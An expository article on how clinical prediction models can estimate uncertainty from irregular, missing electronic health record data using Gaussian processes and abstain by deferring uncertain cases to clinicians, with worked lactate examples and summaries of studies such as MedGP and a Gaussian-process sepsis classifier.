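# Uncertainty and abstention in clinical prediction with irregular and missing data

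## Why a clinical model should sometimes decline to predict

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will suffer an event such as septic shock within the next few hours. Hospitals run these models on electronic health records, which contain patients' vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most models return one number per patient with no indication of how uncertain it is. A model with an abstention rule returns no number when its estimate is too uncertain, and the case can go to a clinician instead.

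A patient in intensive care has a suspected infection. Staff record heart rate and blood pressure every hour, but they have measured lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, only once. That sample, drawn twelve hours ago, was normal at 1.8 millimoles per litre. Blood pressure has drifted down since then, and nobody has repeated the test. A risk model needs a lactate value for the current hour, but the record has none. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) describes a common remedy, which is to carry the last measured value forward or, if staff never measured the variable, to insert the median of the training data. Some systems, such as the early-warning score in *Preserving Informative Presence*, insert a normal value by default. In each case the model receives a plausible lactate value and might report a 4%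 risk of septic shock.

Carrying the value forward can be reasonable because, as Lipton and colleagues explain, staff tend to measure each variable about as often as they expect it to change, so an old value has probably changed little. But this assumption fails when a patient deteriorates before anyone notices, and in the model's input, a 1.8 from twelve hours ago is identical to a 1.8 from ten minutes ago. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, list this among the faults of filling a gap with a single value, since the calculation then treats a guess as certain.

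As an invented example, suppose the model gives a risk of 4% at a lactate of 1.8 and 35% at a lactate of 6, and that lactate has climbed to about 6 in one of every five patients with this record. The risk on the available evidence is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 35%, or about 10%, but the model reports 4%.

### Three reasons to doubt the number

Patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. This is called outcome uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Riley and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of dying within five years. Among 100 people with the same characteristics, the model's users should expect about 30 to die in that time, but the model cannot identify which ones. More training data would make the 30% estimate more precise without making this patient's outcome any more certain. A clinician's judgement helps here, both in deciding how to act on the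 risk and in considering facts missing from the record, such as how the patient looks compared with this morning.

The model may also have learned too little about patients like this one. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the part that more or better training data would reduce. Riley and colleagues expect it to be larger for people with rare combinations of characteristics. The extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, a patient whose data differ from anything in the training set. If the patient with the old lactate is pregnant and the training set included no pregnant women, the 4% is an extrapolation. The remedy is a better model, but nobody can build one during a night shift, so a clinician needs to assess the case.

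Measurement uncertainty is uncertainty about the patient's present state because values are missing, old or noisy. It is the most obvious problem with the old lactate value and the easiest to fix, since a new blood sample would remove most of it.

Much of the literature uses only two categories, outcome and model uncertainty, and distinguishes them by whether more information could reduce them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, present this test but concede that the distinction becomes less clear on closer inspection. In their example, two classes overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second, so an extra measurement removes the "irreducible" uncertainty. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more training cases reduce model uncertainty, while more features per case reduce outcome uncertainty on average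 but can increase model uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of patients.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) extends the objection with a small constructed case. All the training data come from one group, in which outcomes are coin flips. In a second group, a hidden fact fully determines the outcome. A learner that has never seen the second group is ignorant about it, and no amount of further data from the first group will help, but a single case from the second group removes the ignorance completely. Similarly, if a hospital ward uses a model trained on adults to predict a child's outcome, training the model on ten thousand more adults might not reduce its ignorance about children.

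A missing lactate value doesn't fit well under either outcome or epistemic uncertainty. If uncertainty that an extra feature could reduce counts as outcome uncertainty, the missing value belongs there. Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, instead classify missing inputs under epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats missing data as a further source of uncertainty that the two-way split doesn't adequately capture. The main reason to name measurement uncertainty separately is that it calls for a different action, which is to order the test.

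The source of a prediction's uncertainty matters when a decision can be delayed. Staff on a ward can often wait, measure again or ask a colleague, and each of these addresses a different kind of doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, popular among Bayesian statisticians, that someone who has to decide now should use the best available probability, wherever its uncertainty comes from, but this applies only when a decision is compulsory. The CURE-AI proposal by Zikos and colleagues sets rules for responding to different kinds of uncertainty. If uncertainty is high and inputs are missing, the system requests those inputs. If the record is complete and the uncertainty comes from biological variation, the system discourages further tests. If the uncertainty, weighted by the harm a wrong decision could do, passes a safety limit, the system hands the decision to a human. The proposal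 is a blueprint that nobody has yet tested with clinicians. Most current systems could not follow such rules because they merge outcome and model uncertainty into a single confidence score. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* identifies this practice as an overlooked barrier to adoption.

### What it means to abstain

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that a medical model should be able to return "I don't know". In their general rule, f(x) is the ordinary prediction for a patient with data x, and g(x) is a score for how much to rely on that prediction. The system returns f(x) if g(x) is at least some threshold h, and otherwise returns nothing.

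A model abstains when it gives no prediction for a case. It defers when it also hands the case to a clinician, who then decides. A model that leaves a field blank on a screen nobody watches has abstained but not deferred. A model can also abstain for a while and then predict. *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction* (Soleimani, Hensman and Saria, 2017) proposes a detector that can wait for more data before it raises an alarm.

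Coverage is the share of cases for which the model makes a prediction. If a unit has 200 patients and the model gives a risk for 170 of them, coverage is 85%. Raising the threshold h lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Statisticians also use "coverage" for how often an interval or a set of possible answers contains the truth, and the phrase "coverage of the interval" refers to that second meaning.

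Many of these models are black boxes, such as neural networks or boosted trees (long sums of small decision trees), which people use without being able to inspect how they reach their outputs. An abstention rule g can still work with such a model f, because g can be separate from f and use only its inputs and output.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. Calibration is a property of groups, and a fairly weak one by itself. A model that assigned every patient the unit's average death rate would be calibrated overall but could not distinguish one patient from another.

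### Why the record has gaps

Clinical measurements arrive at uneven times that differ between variables and between patients, which is called irregular sampling. Lipton and colleagues used records from a children's intensive care unit where staff took vital signs about once an hour and ran blood tests about once a day. When such a record is laid out on an hourly grid, most of the laboratory cells are empty.

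Statisticians sort missing values into three kinds by why they are missing. M denotes the fact that a value is missing, O everything the record contains, and U the values it lacks.

Values are missing completely at random when neither O nor U affects the chance of a gap, so P(M | O, U) = P(M). Austin and colleagues give the example of a blood sample that the laboratory loses or damages. The patients with gaps are then a representative sample of all patients.

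Values are missing at random when the chance of a gap (M) depends only on the observed values (O) and not on the unobserved ones (U), so that P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). For example, blood test results are missing at random if doctors order the tests less often for older patients, nothing else affects their ordering, and every record states the patient's age. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the name misleads people because the missing values may differ systematically from the measured ones. The condition requires only that other recorded variables account for the difference. In the blood test example, a model given the patient's age can allow for it.

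Values are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on U even after accounting for O. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital example. A doctor sees the rash of shingles, considers the diagnosis obvious and orders no antibody test. The result is missing because it would most likely have been abnormal. If the table of laboratory values contains no sign of the rash, it can't be used to correct for the gap.

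Austin and colleagues warn that no statistical test can distinguish the second situation from the third, because doing so would require the missing values. Developers have to use clinical knowledge to judge which is plausible.

In a hospital, whether a patient is tested depends mostly on what Soleimani and colleagues call the clinician's "index of suspicion". A laboratory test costs money and takes time and blood, so doctors order one to answer a question. A worrying blood count leads to more frequent counts, so the record holds more measurements for the patients doctors are concerned about. A patient without a fever may never get a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and Overmars and colleagues read that gap as a probable normal value. With shingles, a missing test suggested the opposite. The order form rarely helps decide between the two interpretations, because laboratory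 requests, unlike requests for scans, usually omit the clinical question.

This situation is called informative missingness, because whether a patient was tested gives information about the patient or the hospital. An absence of results overnight may mean only that the laboratory was closed, while a result from three in the morning may mean that the case was urgent. For the patient with the old lactate, the lack of a second test could be reassuring if the doctor examined the patient and saw no need for one, but it could also mean that the unit was busy.

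Developers can pass some of this signal to a model by adding an indicator, a variable that equals 1 where a value was filled in and 0 where someone measured it. The indicator may well improve the risk estimate, but it does not by itself add a measure of uncertainty to the single number the model outputs. It also makes the model depend on the habits of the doctors whose records trained it. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) describes patients whose general practitioner never measured their cholesterol because their cardiovascular risk seemed low. The absence of the test then predicts good health. Once doctors learn that the model uses the test, they may start ordering it for different reasons, and its absence may no longer predict good health. This is one cause of missingness shift, where the values that are missing, or how often they are missing,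 change between training and use.

### A well-supported 50% and a poorly supported 2%

When a model reports a probability, judging its confidence by its risk score can be badly misleading. This approach treats scores near 0% or 100% as confident and scores near 50% as unsure, and Kompa and colleagues describe it as the most straightforward kind of uncertainty estimate. It makes sense for a model that has to answer yes or no, because half of its answers will be wrong when the true risk is 50%.

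A simple model could estimate a patient's risk of death from the outcomes of similar patients in its training data. For patient A, who has a full set of fresh measurements, it finds 1,000 matches, of whom 500 died. The estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 53%. For patient B it finds 50 matches, of whom one died. The estimate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%. If the unit starts treatment at a risk of 5%, patient B goes untreated, even though the data are compatible with a risk of 10%. A rule that abstained on estimates near 50% would withhold patient A's estimate and report patient B's, even though patient A's is based on far more data. Real models pool information across patients in more complex ways, but their estimates are also less certain where data are thin.

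The importance of an interval's width also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues imagine a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he were 85 with several other illnesses, he might reasonably skip a biopsy, but a healthy 40-year-old with the same estimate and interval might want more information before deciding.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for some patients. Suppose it predicts a 2% risk for 900 patients. Of these, 800 have recent laboratory results and a true risk of 1%, while 100 have old or missing results and a true risk of 10%. About 18 of the 900 will have the event, which is 2%, so the model appears well calibrated even though it understates the risk fivefold for the 100 patients with old or missing results. Because all 900 have the same score, distinguishing the two groups requires other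 information, such as the age of the measurements, the gaps between them, or the patient's distance from the training data.

Building an abstention rule therefore starts with the patient's record. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can supply a mean and a variance for lactate at every hour, measured or not. Developers then have to carry that variance into a black-box risk model that expects one value per input. They also need a separate score for unfamiliar patients. Conformal tests provide one by ranking how unusual a new case is against reference cases, and the sepsis model COMPOSER already uses this score to determine when to abstain. Developers then have to check calibration among patients with gaps in their records and choose a threshold that weighs the consequences of errors against those of deferrals. Once the model is in use on the ward, clinicians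 have to receive deferred cases in a usable form, and the hospital has to find out whether the model and its deferrals together help patients.

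## Modelling an irregular patient record with a Gaussian process

To put a patchy record on a regular grid, developers first have to choose an interval length, which is a compromise. Shukla and Marlin (2019), in *Interpolation-Prediction Networks for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, point out that a long interval may contain several readings, which developers have to merge, while many short intervals are empty. Developers then have to fill the empty ones.

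### Ways to fill a gap

Carrying the last value forward hides the age of a reading. It also ignores the other variables, as Septiandri, Ming and colleagues (2025) note in *Integrative Analysis and Imputation of Multiple Data Streams via Deep Gaussian Processes*. Filling gaps with the training data's mean ignores even the patient's own earlier readings. Every missing lactate reading gets the same value, so the completed table varies less than real patients do. Jafrasteh, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Processes for Missing Value Imputation*, cite several studies that found mean and median filling inadequate. Neither carrying values forward nor filling with the mean passes any uncertainty to the risk model.

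Developers can include the number of hours since the last measurement along with the missingness indicator, so that training can give older values less weight. (The sepsis model COMPOSER weights old values in its own way.) A model given both inputs still outputs a single number.

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, runs the model on each completed copy and combines the results. The earlier patient's lactate had a one-in-five chance of having risen to 6. Four of five copies might therefore contain 1.8, each giving a risk of 4%, while the fifth contains 6 and gives a risk of 35%. The average is again about 10%, and the spread shows how much the missing value matters. A popular version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), predicts each incomplete variable from the others in turn. Septiandri and colleagues object that it treats each observation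 as independent. A lactate result from three o'clock then doesn't affect the value filled in for four o'clock, unless developers add earlier readings as extra variables.

A Gaussian process works with the actual measurement times, so it needs no intervals, and its variance grows as the last reading ages.

### Gaussian-process regression step by step

In a Gaussian process for lactate, the unknown function f(t) is the patient's true level at time t, and each laboratory result is that level plus a random error with variance σ². The defining assumption is that the true levels at any finite set of times have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Before the first blood sample, this distribution describes which curves are plausible for such a patient, and each result then narrows it.

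The kernel k(t, t′) is the covariance between the levels at two times. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(t, t′) = s² exp(−(t − t′)² / (2ℓ²))

The prior variance s² is the variance of the level before any measurement. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the level can change. The correlation between two levels is 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.14 when they are two apart.

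Suppose staff have taken n readings, with values y. K is the n × n table of kernel values between the measurement times, k* is the list of kernel values between those times and the moment of interest t*, and I is the identity matrix. For a curve whose average is zero, the level at t* has

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(t*, t*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the amount that the readings account for. This is the variance of the true level, so predicting the next laboratory result requires adding σ² for measurement error.

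In this example, lactate is scaled to have an average of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The noise variance is 0.1, the length scale is six hours, and the only reading was 2 standard deviations above average. With one reading, K + σ²I is the number 1.1. Two hours after the reading, the kernel value is exp(−4/72) = 0.946, so the posterior mean is 0.946 × 2 / 1.1 = 1.72 and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.946² / 1.1 = 0.19. After twelve hours, the kernel value is 0.135, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.98.

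| Hours since the reading | Mean | Variance | 95% interval for the true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1.23 to 2.41 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.19 | 0.87 to 2.57 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.67 | −0.50 to 2.70 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.98 | −1.70 to 2.19 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

By twelve hours the estimate is almost that of an untested patient, whereas carrying the value forward would still give 2. Carrying forward and mean filling are both extreme cases of the Gaussian process formula. With no measurement error and a very long length scale, the mean stays at the last reading, as in carrying forward, and the variance stays near zero. With a very short length scale, the mean returns to the average at once, as in mean filling, but the Gaussian process also gives the full prior variance.

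The shape of the kernel also affects the predictions. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck kernel, exp(−|t − t′| / ℓ), which produces jagged curves instead of smooth ones. In the lactate example, this kernel gives the same prediction at twelve hours, but at two hours the mean is 1.30 and the variance is 0.53, nearly three times as large as with the smoother curves.

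Developers usually choose s², ℓ and σ² by maximising the probability of the readings under the model:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is larger when the settings fit the readings well, and the second penalises flexibility. Two lactate results provide very little information for choosing the settings with this formula, so in practice the settings have to be estimated largely from other patients' data.

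### Several signals at once

A multi-output Gaussian process models several signals together, so a new reading of one can make the estimate of another more precise. In the simplest version, the covariance between signal d at time t and signal d′ at time t′ is B(d, d′) × k(t, t′), where the matrix B holds the covariances between signals.

Suppose the lactate reading is twelve hours old, but staff have just measured blood pH, which tends to fall as lactate rises. If the two signals have a correlation of −0.8 and the same noise and length scale, a pH reading 2 standard deviations below average raises the lactate estimate from 0.25 to 1.55 and reduces its variance from 0.98 to 0.42.

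This kernel gives every signal the same length scale, although heart rate can change much faster than most blood results. Futoma and colleagues therefore modelled 34 vital signs and laboratory tests with a sum of three such products, each with its own correlations and length scale. The sepsis model in *MGP-AttTCN* uses a similar sum. Statisticians call this kind of kernel a linear model of coregionalisation. Each table B has to be positive definite so that no combination of signals has a negative variance. Shukla and Marlin list the difficulty of designing such kernels as one of the method's drawbacks.

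The model also requires a lot of computation. It uses one N × N matrix for all N readings across all signals, and the time needed to invert this matrix grows with N³, so doubling the number of readings makes the inversion take eight times as long. The inversion can be faster when staff measure every signal at the same times, but that rarely happens in a hospital.

*Sparse multi-output Gaussian processes for online medical time series prediction* (Cheng, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2020) describes MedGP, a 24-signal model. For a patient with 6,679 readings, one step of fitting took 2,521 seconds on a single processor and 102 seconds on 35. Inverting the matrix took 13 of the 2,521 seconds, and nearly all the rest went on calculating how to adjust the model's 1,114 kernel settings. Cheng and colleagues had to leave out one patient with more than 50,000 measurements, for whom the matrix alone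 would take about 20 gigabytes of memory.

Sparse approximations reduce the cost by summarising the curve at a small number m of artificial times, called inducing points. The fitting procedure chooses where these points lie and what values the curve takes there. The work then grows roughly with N × m². With 6,679 readings and 200 inducing points, that is about 1,100 times less than N³. The drawback is that far from any inducing point the mean returns to the average and the variance to its prior value, even if there is a real reading close by. Too few points can therefore erase a short spike. (MedGP is "sparse" in a different sense. Its prior pushes weak correlations between signals towards zero, and its calculations remain exact.)

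### Tests against readings that staff did take

Nobody knows the true value in a real gap, so researchers withhold known readings and compare them with the model's estimates. Cheng and colleagues tested MedGP on 8,043 patients. University of Pennsylvania hospitals supplied 7,040 patients with sepsis, heart failure or tumours, and the public MIMIC-III database supplied 1,003 intensive care patients with heart failure. MedGP fits a kernel to each training patient, groups similar kernels to get a starting point for new patients, and adjusts the settings after every new reading. It had to predict each signal's next reading without using later data.

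The comparison methods were a separate Gaussian process for each signal, the last value carried forward, and the Probabilistic Subtyping Model, which combines typical disease courses with Gaussian processes.

| Patient group | Signals (of 24) on which MedGP beat separate Gaussian processes | Beat last value | Beat Probabilistic Subtyping Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Heart failure | 21 | 20 | 20 |
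| Tumours | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Heart failure, intensive care | 19 | 14 | 16 |

MedGP's largest gains over separate Gaussian processes were on signals that move together, such as haemoglobin, haematocrit and red cell count. In intensive care, carrying the last value forward did better than MedGP on laboratory values that change in steps, such as mean cell haemoglobin, and also on respiratory rate, platelets and white cell count.

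An abstention rule depends on the variance as well as the mean, so the coverage of the intervals matters at least as much as the error. For all 24 signals, MedGP's 95% intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to 95% than those of separate Gaussian processes. Adjusting the settings to each patient improved coverage for every signal in the three Pennsylvania groups and for 18 signals in intensive care. For some signals, including temperature and carbon dioxide, coverage was lower in intensive care than in the Pennsylvania groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the intensive care patients were less stable.

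In the preprint of the same work, *Sparse Multi-Output Gaussian Processes for Medical Time Series Prediction*, Cheng, Darnell and colleagues (2017) varied the number of kernels in the sum. For two measures of blood clotting, one or two kernels gave a lower error than five, but interval coverage kept improving as more were added. The settings with the most accurate mean did not have the most accurate variance, so a developer who tunes only to reduce error may end up with a poor abstention rule.

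Cheng and colleagues tested MedGP on septic patients only during recovery, after their transfer to a lower-intensity bed. They did this because MedGP assumes that a signal behaves in the same way throughout the modelled period (stationarity), and sepsis violates that assumption. The sepsis result therefore gives little evidence about how MedGP would perform in the hours when a sepsis warning would be useful.

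Septiandri and colleagues tested a more flexible model, a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input of the next. The first layer predicts carbon dioxide, lactate and the difference between sodium and chloride from time. The second predicts blood pH from these three, following a standard account of acid–base chemistry. The algorithm draws several versions of the unmeasured values, calculates a mean and variance from each, and combines them. The final variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, so differences between the means add to the uncertainty. Jafrasteh and colleagues built a related chain of Gaussian processes for records of premature babies, with one for each incomplete variable.

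Septiandri and colleagues applied the deep model to 14 admission windows from a children's intensive care unit, each with 19 to 115 hourly time points, and hid between 10% and 40% of the readings at random. When they hid the three chemistry variables, the deep model had the lowest error at 10% and 20%, roughly matched separate Gaussian processes at 30%, and was slightly worse than them at 40%. It outperformed MICE and using the last value. When they hid pH, an ordinary Gaussian process did best, using the last value came close at 10% and 20%, and the deep model was worse than both. But the ordinary Gaussian process had access to pH readings from after the gap as well as before it, and a bedside system would not have the later readings.

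This is modest evidence about accuracy, because the sample is tiny and real gaps don't occur at random. It is even weaker evidence about uncertainty, because Septiandri and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the hidden values. They do show an example in which the uncertainty about lactate is smaller when only lactate is hidden than when all three variables are, as a linked model should produce.

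### When the variance misleads

The variance formula contains the measurement times, through K and k*, but not the measured values y. With fixed kernel settings, a normal lactate and a very high one give the same variance two hours later. Adding blood pressure to the model doesn't change this, because a falling pressure and a steady one reduce the lactate variance equally if staff measured them at the same times. An abstention rule based on this variance would pick out patients with few recent tests and could miss a frequently tested patient whose results are erratic. Refitting the settings as results arrive, as MedGP does, lets the values affect the variance indirectly, but requires enough results to estimate the settings.

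A wrong length scale can make the intervals far too narrow. In the lactate example, suppose the true length scale is six hours but the developer has set it to 24. Twelve hours after the reading, the model gives a mean of 1.60 and a variance of 0.29, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 2.66. With the true length scale, the mean would be 0.25 and the variance 0.98, so the model's interval would contain the true level only about 37% of the time. This mistake is easy to make with daily blood tests, which contain little information about how much lactate changes within a few hours.

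The model handles sudden deterioration poorly even when the length scale suited the patient's earlier, stable state. Suppose lactate is exactly average at three o'clock and 3 standard deviations above average at four. Under the example's settings, that jump is more than six standard deviations from the model's prediction, and the model treats much of it as measurement error. For five o'clock it predicts a mean of 1.92 with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.53, which excludes the four o'clock reading of 3. The predictive variance is only 0.10 because there are two recent readings.

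Some methods partly address abrupt changes in a patient's record. Futoma and colleagues let the average curve shift after each dose of a drug and then fade back, which accounts for abrupt changes that have a recorded cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest detecting the points at which a patient's pattern changes. In *Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Identifying the Deteriorating Patient*, Colopy (2018) treats step changes in the vital signs of patients who have left intensive care as a warning sign.

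The Gaussian's bell shape can also be wrong for a forecast. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2026) credit Gaussian processes with consistency, meaning that the forecast for one variable stays the same when another is forecast too. But they consider the Gaussian assumption a severe limitation, and use mixtures of distributions to represent several distinct possible outcomes. The earlier patient's lactate was either still 1.8 or had climbed to 6. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance peaks at about 2.6, a level that no such patient has.

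### Modelling when and why staff measured

All the formulas so far take the measurement times as given. In full, the probability of a record depends on both the results and their timing:

p(values, times) = ∫ p(values | f, times) p(times | f) p(f) df

The usual likelihood leaves out p(times | f), the chance that staff would measure at those times if the patient's true levels were f. This is harmless when the decision to test depends only on what the record already contains (the missing-at-random condition). But when a doctor orders a lactate test because the patient looks grey, which the record doesn't mention, the omitted term contains information about the lactate level.

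One response is to give the measurement pattern to the risk model as a separate input. Futoma and colleagues add a list of the laboratory tests that staff have taken since the previous hour. Shukla and Marlin instead calculate an intensity for each signal at time r, which is a smoothed count of the readings nearby:

λ(r) = Σⱼ exp(−α(r − tⱼ)²)

Here the tⱼ are the measurement times and α controls how quickly a reading's contribution fades. The intensity is high when tests cluster together and low during long gaps, and training determines how each relates to the outcome. For every signal, their network uses this intensity alongside a smooth trend and a short-term component. Its interpolation is more flexible than the Gaussian process it replaces but does not provide a variance.

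A more complete model would include p(times | f) and let the rate of testing depend on the patient's true level. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of patients with a given record have a high lactate, and that doctors order the test at a rate of 0.2 per hour when it is high and 0.02 per hour when it is normal. A patient whose lactate stayed high would have a 9% chance of going twelve hours without a test, compared with 79% if it stayed normal. After twelve hours without a test, the probability of a high lactate falls from 20% to about 3%.

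The drop from 20% to 3% depends on the assumed testing rates. If an overstretched ward orders lactate at 0.02 per hour for every patient, the same gap carries no information and the probability stays at 20%, but a model with the old rates would still give 3%.

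## Carrying uncertainty about missing measurements into a black-box risk model

A Gaussian process estimates a mean and a variance for lactate at every hour, but a neural network or a set of boosted trees takes a single lactate value. Developers can pass the mean to the risk model and discard the variance, which just fills the gap with a better guess. To keep the variance, they can draw many plausible versions of the patient's record from the Gaussian process and run the risk model on each one, a method called Monte Carlo propagation.

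### From plausible records to a range of risks

The Gaussian process describes the patient's unknown values, across all signals and hours, with a list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. One complete record z is

z = μ + Rξ

where ξ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and R is a matrix that satisfies RRᵀ = Σ. Because Σ links neighbouring hours and related signals, a draw with a high lactate at eleven o'clock will usually have a high lactate at noon and a low blood pH as well. Drawing each value separately would produce records that jump about as no real patient's do.

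The risk model f then computes a risk for each draw, f(z₁), f(z₂) and so on. The average of these risks estimates the patient's risk given the available measurements, and the middle 90% of the risks form an interval. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any black-box model.

In the lactate example, the only reading was 2 standard deviations above average. Suppose the risk model is

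risk = logistic(−3 + 1.5x)

where x is lactate in standard deviations from average and logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). With the same kernel settings as before, the risks are:

| Hours since the reading | Risk at the mean lactate | Average risk over the draws | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 27% to 62% |
| 2 | 40% | 41% | 18% to 66% |
| 6 | 21% | 26% | 3% to 66% |
| 12 | 7% | 12% | 1% to 45% |
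| 24 | 5% | 10% | 0.4% to 37% |

After twelve hours, a model that receives only the mean lactate gives a risk of 7%, which is too low. The average risk across the possible lactate values is 12%, because risk rises more when the true lactate is above the estimate than it falls when the true lactate is below it. The risk is 24% if the true lactate is one standard deviation above the estimate and 2% if it is one below. There is a one-in-five chance that the patient's actual lactate implies a risk above 20%. A unit that reviews everyone with a risk of at least 10% would miss this patient if it used the 7% estimate.

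The width of the risk interval is a poor guide to how much is known about lactate. The interval narrows from 47 percentage points at two hours to 37 at twenty-four, even though the old reading is worthless by then. This happens because the logistic curve flattens near zero, so a wide range of low and middling lactates all give a small risk. A rule that abstained whenever the interval was wider than 40 points would withhold the two-hour estimate and report the twenty-four-hour one. Measuring the width before the logistic step, on the scale of −3 + 1.5x, avoids this problem.

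Estimating the interval also takes many more draws than estimating the average. With ten draws, the average at twelve hours has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and there is a 60% chance that none of the ten comes from the top 5% of risks.

The interval shows roughly where the model's output would fall if staff measured lactate now, so it covers only uncertainty about the missing lactate value. It ignores error in the numbers −3 and 1.5, which the developers estimated from a limited set of patients. If staff measured lactate and found it close to the estimate, the interval would narrow around a risk of 7%, even for a pregnant patient whom the training data did not prepare the model for. The interval's accuracy also depends on the Gaussian process being right. If the developers had set the length scale to 24 hours instead of six, the twelve-hour result would be 36%, with an interval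 from 13% to 68%.

### The Gaussian-process adapter

Developers can fit the Gaussian process first and train the risk model on its output afterwards. Li and Marlin (2016), in *A scalable end-to-end Gaussian process adapter for irregularly sampled time series classification*, trained the two together. Their adapter converts each irregular series into means and covariances at a fixed set of times, and draws from these go into a classifier. Training minimises the expected loss,

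E[ℓ(f(z), y)]

where y is the true label, ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and the average is over draws of z. Since z = μ + Rξ, a small change in a kernel setting changes each draw in a way the computer can calculate. The training algorithm can therefore trace the classifier's errors back through the draws and adjust the length scale and noise variance along with the network's weights. This is end-to-end training.

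The time needed for exact draws grows with the cube of the series length. Li and Marlin combined two approximations that make it grow roughly linearly, and their method was between ten and a thousand times faster in their tests.

They tested the adapter on recordings of hand gestures, not on patients. The data contained eight kinds of gesture, with 3,582 recordings for training and 896 for testing, and they kept a random 10% of the points in each recording. They compared two ways of setting the kernel (fitting it to the readings alone or training it end to end) and two ways of training the classifier (on the means alone or on draws). For a convolutional network, the accuracies were:

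| Kernel settings | Trained on means | Trained on draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the readings | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Trained end to end | 89.8% | 91.4% |

Training on draws also helped a simpler neural network and, by a smaller amount, logistic regression. The gain from 89.8% to 91.4% is 14 gestures out of 896.

In all of these tests, the uncertainty affected training, perhaps by teaching the network not to rely on values that vary a lot between draws, but the trained classifier received only the posterior mean when it made a prediction. Two recordings with the same means and very different variances would therefore get the same prediction. Li and Marlin give a formula for predicting with the full distribution, but chose the mean because it is faster.

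As a side effect, the expected loss also penalises a network whose predictions differ between draws. Suppose one in eight patients with a certain record has the event. A network that gives 12.5% on every draw has an average logarithmic loss of 0.38. If it gives 1% on half of the draws and 24% on the other half, the average prediction is the same but the loss rises to 0.50. A high lactate in a draw is only a guess, so it doesn't predict the outcome as well as a measured high lactate would. Training therefore pushes the network to respond less to lactate, and can push the Gaussian process towards a smaller variance. Both changes narrow the interval that an abstention rule would use. Li and Marlin mention an alternative that averages the predictions before calculating the loss, which would remove this penalty.

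### A Gaussian process joined to a recurrent network for sepsis

*Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (Futoma, Hariharan and Heller, 2017) applied the adapter to records of 49,312 admissions to Duke University's hospitals over 18 months. Of these admissions, 21.4% involved sepsis. A multi-output Gaussian process filled in hourly values for 34 vital signs and laboratory tests. Some of these tests, such as ammonia, were available for only 2% to 4% of admissions. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, took in draws from the Gaussian process along with the patient's drugs and 35 facts known at admission. As in the gesture study, the training was end to end, with ten draws for each patient.

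The risk score is the average of the network's output over the draws, so uncertainty about missing measurements affects each prediction, as it did in the lactate example, where it raised the risk from 7% to 12%. But the model reports only this average, so a clinician cannot tell a 12% based on fresh results from a 12% with an interval from 1% to 45%. Keeping the individual outputs would have required no new training, although ten draws would be too few for a good interval.

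Comparing the full model with a version trained and run on the means alone isolates the effect of uncertainty. The full model was modestly better. When both models were set to catch 85% of sepsis cases, they had similar precision (the share of alarms that are correct) shortly before sepsis began, and the full model's advantage was largest about three to seven hours earlier. The full model had a clearer advantage over a recurrent network without a Gaussian process. That network carried old values forward and had no missingness indicators. The gain was 4.3% in the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

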